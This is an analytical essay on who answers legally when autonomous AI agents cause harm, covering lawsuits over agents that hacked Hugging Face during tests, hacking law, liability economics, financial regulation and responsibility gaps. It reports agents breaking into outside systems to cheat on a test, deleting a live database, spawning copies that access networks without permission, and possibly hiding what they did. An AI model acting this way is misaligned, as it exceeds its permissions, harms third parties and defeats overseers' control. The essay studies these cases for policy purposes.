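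The reply is stronger when an agent needs broad access to be useful. A developer usually loses little by testing a model's hacking ability offline. But PocketOS wanted an agent that could repair its software, and every restriction would have made the agent safer but less helpful. A company that grants only the access a task requires, keeps separate backups and still suffers a loss has a much better claim that it didn't control what happened. None of these four cases is quite like that, because in each one someone had left out a precaution.

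So Ferguson can be right about who should answer for the harm. The tool analogy is still misleading about control, because it suggests that a person directed the harmful act. These companies controlled the settings and limits, which is a good reason to hold them responsible, but they could have had that control without anyone having considered the act.

### Why hacking law may not reach the company

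Ferguson's approach suits consumer protection law, which doesn't require proof that a company meant to cause harm, but hacking law depends on what someone meant or knew. Five days after Ferguson's speech, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee to take any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like a criminal indictment that contained the defendant's confession.

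*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why the actual reports do not amount to a confession. Justice Department policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had asked an agent to enter a stranger's computer. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current Act to bring charges over these hacks.

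Carelessness can't easily substitute for intent. Part of the Act covers people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed a computer. An executive who ignored every warning about the sandbox might be reckless about a break-in without having intended one. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's exposure under the Act as an open question when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

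Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know they could do it, but that it can't say so after the second, third or fourth time. The complaint that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November 2026 offers some support for this. Stanciuc reports that it lists earlier cases, including one at RubyGems, a software repository, and one at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. If OpenAI's managers knew about these cases before July, they knew that something similar might happen again.

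That may still not be the knowledge the Act requires. A company with 10,000 delivery vans knows that one of its drivers will probably injure someone this year, but it doesn't knowingly injure that person. Kajunju's argument would work better if a company had seen where a test led and then repeated it with the same safeguards off. Once a risk is nearly certain, expecting a result is hard to distinguish from knowing about it. Prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that the company had reached that point.

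The intent problem arises only when nobody wanted the access. In March 2026 a federal court provisionally blocked a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity, which had been logging in to customers' Amazon accounts to shop for them. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the customers had agreed to this but Amazon had not, and the court thought that was enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Perplexity appealed. Its designers had built the agent to do this, so the court could find intent in the design. Hacking law may therefore be easier to use against a company whose agent shops with the customer's permission than against one whose agents break into dozens of organisations by accident.

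One lawsuit is testing whether a state hacking law goes further. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else's system to be accessed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI launched the agents, which helps LASST argue that it caused the access, but showing that it did so knowingly is harder. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

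LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. This removes a defence but doesn't prove what OpenAI knew. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

Vicarious liability doesn't solve the problem either, because it requires a wrongdoer. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that behaviour is wrongful in this sense only if it breaches a legal duty, and an AI agent has none. This is why Ohm's substitution changes so much. An OpenAI employee who hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test would have broken the law, and the company might have had to answer for the employee. If an agent did the same thing, there may be no wrongdoer, unless legislators accept proposals to give agents duties of their own.

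At least under hacking law, then, a company can have control without being answerable. OpenAI could have isolated its test properly, but its failure to do so may not be enough to make it guilty of hacking. But Ohm told the senators that other laws might all apply, namely negligence, product liability and laws against unfair or deceptive practices. Negligence looks promising for Hugging Face because the missing precautions are easy to name. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises a harder case, where even reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an agent will harm outsiders. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution would not be negligent, so its victims would bear the loss.

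Ohm asked legislators to consider strict liability for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That would deal with the worst outcomes, but it probably would not have covered the attack that prompted the hearing, which hit a platform for sharing AI models and injured nobody.

### What regulators have done

The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported on 30 September that a spokesperson had declined to comment further. Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reported the same day that the agency would probably demand information from the companies within weeks. By early December, the FTC had announced no charges or settlement.

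METR's inclusion is awkward because others are relying on it to establish what happened. It is investigating Anthropic's incidents, and OpenAI brought in METR and the research group Redwood Research to assess how the models behaved in the Hugging Face attack (OpenAI, 2026). A court might have to rely on an evaluator that was itself under scrutiny, though being investigated does not establish wrongdoing.

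The agency can act against unfair practices without proving intent, but it has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Hugging Face is a business, so the agency may have to base its case on harm to the people whose data the agents reached. It also usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have to answer at length for what their agents did without paying anything.

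California went further on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. Neither claim requires Bonta to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. According to Xinhua, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

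Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far higher if the judge counted every person OpenAI had misled as a violation. Changing its practices and giving up profits would probably matter more to OpenAI than $400,000 in penalties.

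Ferguson worries that companies will use the phrase "lost control" as an excuse. In this lawsuit, Bonta uses OpenAI's own count of such incidents against it, as evidence that it should have acted sooner. The two positions are compatible, because a company may have no control over its agents during a test and still have had control over whether to run it.

Congress has not decided whether this calls for new law. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats wanted new security requirements for AI companies, while Republicans complained that federal authorities weren't enforcing existing laws.

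### Chains of agents

All the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one company, OpenAI, which was easy to name once it had recognised its own test. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, it didn't know whose model was behind the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts. OpenAI identified itself five days later. If it had not, Hugging Face might have had detailed records of the attack but nobody to sue.

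Finding who controlled an outcome would be even harder if the agents had different owners. Suppose a traveller tells her agent to move her holiday back by a day, but not to cancel anything non-refundable. Her agent contacts a travel company's agent, which contacts an airline's agent and then a hotel's, and the hotel's agent passes the job to one that manages its rooms. Along the way, an agent summarises the request and leaves out the condition about refunds, so the last agent cancels a non-refundable £2,000 room.

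Each of the five owners may have built a reliable product. But if each agent passes on the condition correctly 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, roughly one such request in twenty would go wrong. An owner that perfected its own agent would only reduce the combined failure rate from about 5 per cent to about 4 per cent.

The traveller can probably still hold the travel company answerable, because she has a contract with it and could sue without proving which agent lost the condition. If she wins, the company may try to recover the money from the other agents' owners, and how much it recovers will depend on its contracts with them. PYMNTS, drawing on an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, notes that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators, and that a court may disregard them and consider who designed or controlled an agent in practice. In this chain,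 that might be five companies, each controlling one step.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes dividing responsibility in such cases by a "Downstream Principle", under which whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. The language model doesn't have to answer a request, the software around it doesn't have to act on the answer, and the person at the end doesn't have to use the service. Responsibility therefore tends to fall mainly on the owner of the agent that acted, and partly on the user who chose to rely on it.

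One advantage of the rule is that people can apply it without finding out what anybody intended. But the power to refuse is only part of control. The agent that cancelled the room received an ordinary cancellation request, with no sign that a condition was missing, so under the rule its owner would answer for accepting a message that looked normal. The rule is more convincing in the PocketOS case, where the cloud provider could have paused before acting on any request to delete a live database.

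Burgess accepts that an agent's decision may have no traceable causal connection to any particular human. Different people may own the parts, none of them determines the behaviour directly, and the combination can change with every request. He thinks investigators could still locate a failure if they had detailed enough records of what each part was supposed to do. For the lost holiday, they might compare the messages and find that the airline's agent had dropped the condition. They would then know which company's product had failed, but there might be no person at the airline who had decided to leave the condition out.

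## Does making someone liable bring control back?

The traveller's condition about refunds was dropped before the last agent in the chain cancelled her £2,000 room, but nobody decided to drop it. A defender of liability can accept this and still want the travel company to pay. On this view, liability gives the company a reason to take control before the next cancellation, but it isn't evidence that anyone controlled this one.

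If the company has to pay £2,000 every time a chain of agents wrongly cancels a room, it can set limits to reduce these payments, such as making its agent check with the traveller before any cancellation that loses money. It can also test the agent on awkward requests and monitor a sample of real ones. If the losses continue, it can give cancellations back to its staff. Each of these steps would increase people's causal control, mostly through the system's settings and limits.

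This is the best argument for relying on liability, because it works even if the defendant could not have changed the outcome that led to the lawsuit. But it is a prediction about how companies will behave, and it holds only under certain conditions:

- The company can foresee the kind of harm, though not necessarily which traveller will lose which room.
- It has a precaution available that costs less than the damages it would avoid.
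- It can afford the damages. The threat of a £1 million judgment means little to a company that owns £10,000.
- Victims or regulators are likely to catch it. If no one can tell which of five agents dropped the condition, the owner of the faulty one has little to fear.

Someone who knows only that a company is liable doesn't know whether these conditions hold, so they can't tell whether the company has taken control.

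### A $50 million firm and a $1 billion risk

This argument fits Learned Hand's test of negligence, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. If a precaution makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out, only the reduction counts. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm its negligence causes will therefore take the precautions that save more than they cost.

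A firm that can't pay in full has different incentives. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets runs an AI system that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $0.5 million a year (1 per cent of $50 million). The firm could cut the chance of harm to 0.1 per cent by spending $2 million a year.

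| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| Firm's expected liability | $0.5 million | $0.05 million | $0.45 million |

The precaution costs $2 million and saves society $9 million, so a firm that skips it is plainly negligent. This firm skips it anyway, because the precaution would save the firm itself only $0.45 million. The firm would need about $222 million in assets for its own saving to match the cost.

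A low chance that victims will prove their case has a similar effect. By taking the precaution, a firm with $1 billion in assets would save the full $9 million if victims always proved their case, but only $1.8 million if they did so one time in five. It would then have no financial reason to take the precaution either.

Real firms are less calculating than this. Directors may care about reputation or about the people a system could hurt. Firms can also fail to take precautions that are clearly in their interest. Nobody at Knight Capital checked its eighth server, even though the firm was risking its own money.

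### Insurance, inspections and personal liability

Compulsory insurance could change the firm's decision. An insurer that covered the whole $1 billion would have to charge at least $10 million a year without the precaution, but could charge about $1 million with it. The firm would then save about $9 million in premiums by spending $2 million on the precaution. The firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would pay $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $0.5 million. Legislators would have to require it, as they do for drivers.

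The insurer also has to know whether the firm has taken the precaution. If the insurer charges every firm the same premium, this removes even the $0.45 million incentive. Insurers have far fewer past claims for AI agents than for cars, and might refuse to cover a $1 billion risk. Under a compulsory scheme, a firm that was refused cover at least could not legally run the system.

Regulators can act before any harm occurs. If the firm faced a 60 per cent chance each year of a $3 million fine for operating without the precaution, its expected fine would be $1.8 million. With the $0.45 million saving on liability, the precaution would save the firm $2.25 million, which is more than the $2 million it costs. The firm's lack of assets no longer protects it, because it can afford a $3 million fine.

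Managers who are personally liable have different incentives from shareholders, because they pay for precautions with the firm's money. If a manager earns a bonus of 1 per cent of profits, a $2 million precaution costs the manager $20,000. If a disaster would cost the manager $5 million in fines and lost earnings, cutting its probability from 1 to 0.1 per cent is worth $45,000 to the manager. The manager therefore has a reason to buy the precaution, even though the firm's shareholders do not.

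But the manager may find protection for much less than $2 million. If regulators excuse anyone who can produce minutes, risk reports and a consultant's letter, the manager can buy those and leave the chance of disaster at 1 per cent. The effect of liability therefore depends heavily on what managers have to prove.

### Financial regulators and human review

Financial regulators have begun to doubt that a person can check everything an AI system does, but they still want people to answer for it. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that this kind of review was breaking down as firms used more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). By May, executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, were also questioning it and thought retaining overall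 accountability was more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

The FSB's June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes oversight as meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Liability directly provides only the incentive. A bank that faces a large penalty has a reason to give its reviewers more time and authority, but the penalty won't give them the ability to recognise a bad payment.

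The FSB therefore also suggests practical measures. Banks can reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, investigate those who approve everything, require two approvals for large transactions, and keep agents from reaching payment systems directly. The FSB says institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even where AI does most of the monitoring, but neither this statement nor the suggested measures are binding.

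Its case studies give some evidence that financial firms take the steps the deterrence argument predicts. One large bank tested a machine-learning model for its trading business, found that it did not consistently beat the existing non-AI model, and postponed using it. Other banks, which remain accountable for AI they buy from vendors, ask the vendors for standard disclosures, check release notes for new AI features the bank has not approved, and negotiate contracts that require notice of changes.

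However, the FSB chose these cases as illustrations and doesn't name the banks. The trading bank also had its own money at stake, so it might have postponed the model even without the threat of liability.

On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the possibility of new rules for agentic AI at a European Central Bank forum. In the speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that central banks had to keep the next technological surprise from becoming a test of financial stability. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) quotes her remark that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and describes the speech as a potential shift after years of officials insisting that those frameworks were sufficient.

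The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has so far relied on existing rules. In December 2025, FCA executive Jessica Rusu said it would use them to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, applies those rules to AI agents. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether they build a system or buy it. A firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

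A firm that could show all this would have much of the knowledge needed for control, so these expectations are more useful than requiring a signature. But they apply to the system as a whole, and a firm could meet them without anyone having considered a particular payment.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send AI agents to deal with them. A bank has to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. Albu reports that the FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payment instructions from agents, and what liabilities they might take on by doing so. A bank that decides the liabilities are too great can refuse those instructions, which is the kind of response defenders of liability hope for.

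Customers also have some control. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), separate guidance tells them they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits they set beforehand.

Some of the technology companies that control an agent's design may have to answer to the FCA too. A company may need authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or makes payments, even if the company calls itself a technology provider.

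### What counts as a reasonable step?

Personal liability in British finance comes mainly from the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 after regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for the financial crisis. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi explain in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that named individuals are accountable for defined areas of the business and must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to meet that responsibility. They note that the FCA's Mills Review would keep this foundation but have the regime evolve.

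A reasonable-steps test resembles negligence because it requires managers to use the control they have, without expecting them to control every outcome. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new IT platform, which locked many customers out of their accounts. The regulators found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main IT supplier properly. Before the move, he could have demanded better evidence that the supplier was ready, so his answerability matched his control fairly well.

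A manager in charge of an AI agent may have to make that kind of judgement again whenever the developer updates the model. Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review* highlights the review's concern that accountability is becoming more complex between firms, senior managers, technology suppliers and model developers. A manager can't take reasonable steps to deal with a change that nobody has told them about, although one reasonable step might be to insist on a contract that requires notice of updates.

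Critics say managers can't tell what the FCA would accept. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, says it sheds little light on what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). He also argues that AI has exposed a gap in the accountability of senior managers.

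The November expectations, published six days after Rundle's article, partly address this criticism by setting out what firms need to understand. But a manager who knows that an agent needs real-time controls still may not know whether to test it 1,000 times or 100,000 times, or how many mistakes are acceptable. A manager who can't tell which precautions will count has a reason to choose the ones that are easiest to document. More precise rules might have a similar effect, because managers could follow a checklist and stop there. The best standard would probably specify results a firm can measure, such as the share of planted errors its reviewers catch.

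It is hard to tell whether the regime has changed how managers behave. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, a large majority of the firms surveyed said that it had improved individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and such a survey can't show how they would have behaved without the regime. The survey also predates AI agents, so it provides little evidence about whether managers will control them better.

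In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) expects that AI may eventually push the law the other way, towards making the company itself answerable, with managers' personal fault mattering little. British and Canadian courts must usually look for an individual wrongdoer. Petrin thinks it would be more suitable to ask whether the enterprise as a whole fell below an objective standard of care.

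That would make companies easier to catch. But if it also reduced personal liability, no one at the $50 million firm would have a financial reason to spend $2 million. A regulator could use both kinds of liability, since they solve different problems.

### When no precaution was practicable

Liability can't make people more careful if, in practice, they could have done nothing to prevent the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think in *How to Count AIs* that this will often be true of people who use AI agents. In their opening story, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant launches 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' AI systems. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network without permission.

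The user had tapped "Yes" once and declined to read the technical details. The faster connection would not have been worth the burden of supervising every agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that in cases like this, holding the human liable deters nothing and may seem "unfair, performative, and ineffective".

Liability would not have made the user more careful, but it could still affect whether people use such an agent at all. Suppose the faster connection is worth $100 a year, and the agent causes an average of $300 of harm a year that nobody can reduce by taking more care. Under strict liability, the user would lose $200 a year on average and would do better to switch the agent off. Under negligence, a user who had taken reasonable care would pay nothing for the harm and could keep using the agent.

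But if the connection were worth $1,000 a year, even a strictly liable user would keep the agent and pay for the harm. The victims would be compensated, but the user would have no more control than before.

Petrin thinks true gaps in accountability are "possible but likely rare", because someone can usually trace the harm to a failure in an AI system's design, testing, deployment or supervision. Petrin's two exceptions are unforeseeable harm that occurs although everyone took reasonable care, and offences that require an intention or knowledge that nobody had.

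The best-known incidents so far support Petrin's view of precautions. Someone had left out a precaution at Air Canada, at PocketOS and in the tests that reached real companies. Even in the story about the internet connection, the assistant's developer could perhaps have restricted which networks its agents could join. Arbel and colleagues have a stronger case about future agents that work for longer with less supervision, and about users, who can take fewer precautions than developers.

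### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues want the law to give AI agents incentives of their own. They compare an agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Wal-Mart's managers may have had no practical way to prevent the killings, but the employee could have chosen not to commit them, so it would be perverse if only Wal-Mart could be liable. An AI agent may likewise be in the best position to avoid a harmful act. But it has no money of its own, and someone can copy or delete it in seconds, so a court has nothing to penalise.

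Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would work like this:

1. Identifiable people own the company and disclose that they do, but AI agents run it.
2. The agent in charge holds a secret digital key, which it uses to sign the company's actions. It can give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100.
3. Every signed action legally counts as the company's own. The company can hold property, make contracts and be sued.
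4. Any damages come out of the company's assets, which also pay for the computing power that its agents need to run.

An agent that pursues a goal through an A-corp would therefore have a reason to avoid expensive harm and to authorise other agents carefully. A badly run A-corp would lose its money, and its agents would stop operating. The proposal requires AI systems to pursue goals and respond to costs, but not to be conscious.

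The signatures would be useful even if the incentives failed. For the cancelled hotel room, they could show which agent acted, on whose authority, and who owned the company behind it. Victims would be more likely to find a defendant, and owners would have more reason to take precautions.

It is less certain that agents would respond to damages as the proposal assumes. Arbel and colleagues' evidence is an interactive simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as legal incentives change. A model that reacts to a penalty in a simulation may not do so during a long task, especially if it will finish the task before any court takes the money. An agent that does respond may also have a reason to hide what it has done. Arbel and colleagues expect AI systems to obscure who was involved in acts that could lead to liability.

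Even if the incentives worked, they would not give people control over what the agents did. The owners would choose how much money to put at risk and could benefit from safer behaviour, but the agents would still decide which precautions to take.

A further objection is that A-corps would let people escape liability. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners would normally lose only what they had invested. An A-corp with $50 million would then have the same incentives as the firm in the earlier example, so it would skip the $2 million precaution. If the owners had invested only $1 million, the A-corp's expected liability would be just $10,000 a year. The owners could keep the profits in good years and leave victims with nearly all of the loss in a bad one.

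Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability would not always protect owners. Courts could make owners pay if they had underfunded the company, mixed its assets with their own, or used it to hide fraud. Limited liability would also not protect owners who had ordered the wrongful act or people who had negligently built a harmful AI system. Arbel and colleagues add that it would encourage people to use A-corps instead of releasing agents anonymously, but they are willing to drop it if experience shows that owners should pay more.

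The rule about underfunded companies matters most here, but courts would apply it only after the harm, when the owners might have little left. For a $1 billion risk, legislators would do better to require minimum assets or insurance in advance. In the example, assets of $50 million would fall short of the $222 million needed to make the precaution worthwhile.

Whether limited liability makes things worse depends on who would otherwise be liable. Someone harmed by an agent with no traceable owner would be much better off with a claim against an A-corp that has $50 million. But if a bank with $50 billion moved its AI agents into an A-corp with $50 million, the bank might have a reason to drop precautions it takes now. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the bank to register its agents and sign their actions while keeping the bank fully liable.

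## When does a clear defendant hide a loss of human control?

If legislators kept a bank fully liable for everything its AI agents did, an applicant refused a loan would always have someone to sue. But she couldn't tell from the defendant's name whether anyone at the bank had made, checked or noticed the decision. The bank could hand its lending decisions over to software in small steps, and the same name would appear on the refusal letters and court papers throughout.

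### One bank at five stages

Each row below describes the same bank at a later date.

| Stage | How the bank handles an application | What people at the bank still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | An officer reads the file and decides | Each result, within the bank's lending policy |
| Officer with a score | An officer reads the file and a model's score, and sometimes disagrees with the model | Most of the difficult results, and the policy |
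| Sign-off | An officer approves nearly every recommendation without opening the file | The model and the cut-off, and each result on paper |
| Automatic | The model accepts or refuses, and no officer takes part | The model and the cut-off |
| Agent-run | An AI agent moves the cut-off, replaces the model when it finds a better one, and picks which borrowers to pursue | The agent's goal, such as a profit target, and whether to keep using it |

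We assume the bank's duty to treat applicants lawfully is non-delegable, like the hospital's duty to its patients. Not every lending rule works this way, but the American duty to give reasons for a refusal comes close.

An applicant can then sue the bank at any of the five stages, and the bank must account for the refusal. She would bring the same claim against the same defendant whether an officer had spent an hour on her file or an agent had changed the lending policy overnight, so her ability to sue does not show which happened.

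The duty hides the change because it ensures that applicants still have someone to sue. If agent-run lending left them with nobody to sue, the first failed lawsuits would alert judges and reporters. With the duty in place, lawsuits go ahead as usual. This is no reason to abolish the duty, since applicants are better off when they have a claim. But anyone who wants to know how the bank reaches its decisions has to examine its internal workings.

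### What a defendant does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact:

odds of control after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if someone had control, divided by the chance of seeing it if nobody did.

Suppose an observer looks at 1,000 wrongful refusals by many different banks. In 400 of them, someone at the bank could have prevented the refusal by an informed choice at some point. In the other 600, nobody could. The odds of control in any one case are 2 to 3, a probability of 40 per cent. If the applicant can sue in all 1,000 cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, so finding a defendant doesn't change those odds.

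This would hardly change if the legal system were less perfect. If applicants could find a defendant in 95 per cent of the cases where humans had control and 80 per cent of the cases where they did not, finding one would raise the probability of human control to only 44 per cent.

A finding of negligence is much better evidence, because the court has to identify a precaution that someone should have taken. Suppose courts find negligence in 60 of the 400 cases with control (15 per cent) and in 12 of the 600 without it (2 per cent). The likelihood ratio is 7.5, so a finding of negligence raises the odds of control to 5 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent. The 12 findings without control might result from hindsight, or from an objective standard like the one the learner driver in *Nettleship v Weston* could not meet.

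The lack of such a finding is only weak evidence that no one had control. Someone had control in 340 of the 928 cases without one, or 37 per cent, which is barely below the original 40. People who could have prevented a refusal were not necessarily careless, for instance if the precaution would have cost far more than it was worth.

The court's reasons reveal more about who had control than its verdict does. If it finds that an officer should have opened the file, the officer had a real decision to make. If it finds that the directors should have tested the agent before letting it set policy, people had control over the launch, but the applicant still doesn't know whether anyone could have changed her refusal. A settlement without admissions usually leaves both matters open.

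### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers have mostly asked the reverse question, whether anyone can fairly answer for a machine that nobody controls. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that responsibility requires control and explains how control normally passes from a manufacturer to a user. A product's operating manual tells the user what to expect from it, and even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

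A manual can't reliably describe how a machine will behave if the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The mistake also doesn't prove that the lift was defective, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for what they do.

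Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. The law can fill a responsibility gap by making the bank liable without fault, but Matthias's point about control would still be true.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that the gap exists. They define it as a case in which blame is fitting but there is no human to blame. They argue that this is incoherent because fitting blame implies a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. A defender of Matthias could avoid this argument by instead defining the gap as a case in which people want to blame someone and find no suitable person.

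Their other argument is harder to avoid. People who think they have found a gap have often overlooked one of two possibilities:

- Nobody is to blame. A sober, careful driver who is dazzled by the sun may cause a terrible accident without deserving any blame.
- Someone is to blame indirectly, as a drunk driver is for getting into the car. When a machine does harm, the indirect blame may belong to its designers, its manufacturer or the regulators who allowed it.

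In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that people should worry about "control gaps". A machine has a control gap if it has less control than it ought to have and so exposes others to an unacceptable risk. Their later paper extends the idea to organisations and argues that the people who build, run and regulate these systems have a duty to close such gaps.

This is a better question to ask about the agent-run bank because a regulator can ask it before anyone sues. The bank might promptly pay every judgment against it and still refuse far more people than it should. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further and proposes splitting the old concept into two terms, one for gaps in knowledge and one for misaligned control.

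### Answering without fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he borrows a case from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not prevent it.

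Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable in this sense if they caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, whether or not they did anything wrong. This is less severe than strict liability, because a driver who shows that he took proper care has given a good answer and can escape blame. Under strict liability, his care would make no difference.

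If the lorry drives itself, the engineers, testers, owner and safety consultants may all have contributed to the accident. Kiener would make each of them answer for it. Sharing this duty with others doesn't reduce it for anyone, although those who contributed more may have a stronger one. An engineer whose faulty backup system never switched on would not have to answer for the crash, because that system did not cause it.

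Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply this idea to people who deploy AI agents. They expect the deployer to write an agenda in advance that sets out the agent's purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh and the situations in which it must ask for help. The deployer then reads the agent's records and revises the agenda.

In Baum and colleagues' main example, the head of a research group lets an agent handle dozens of e-mails an hour. Suppose the agent keeps declining one student's meeting requests, until the student has no supervision. The group's head did not foresee the refusals or control each one. In their view, she gave up that kind of control when she delegated the work, but she must still answer to the student because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against this type of harm.

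This is a moral theory, but it separates answering from controlling more clearly than most legal rules do. Strict moral answerability applies even when the person could not have caught the particular harm, so it can't be evidence that they were able to. It implies only that they had an earlier chance to take some precaution, as almost anyone who deploys an agent does. The theory covers one person supervising agents, and Baum and colleagues say it would need more work before it applied to an institution such as a bank.

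They accept that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, but reply that their requirements make a pretence easier to detect. For example, a system that produces a million explanations fails their test if no human can read them. They also think companies should delay deploying a high-risk agent that nobody can oversee properly. This last requirement would do the most to preserve control, but obeying it would be expensive for a company whose competitors had already deployed such agents.

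### When every institution delegates

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind of competition could cost humanity its influence over the economy, culture and governments, even if no AI system ever disobeyed an instruction. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Institutions serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
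2. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Governments that live on oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens than governments that live on taxes.
3. Institutions that insist on keeping people involved lose out to those that don't.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence politics.

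People may keep their formal positions even as they lose control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which citizens still vote and politicians still pass laws, but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. On a smaller scale, the agent-run bank still has directors, a chief executive and a senior manager in charge of lending, and a court could summon any of them.

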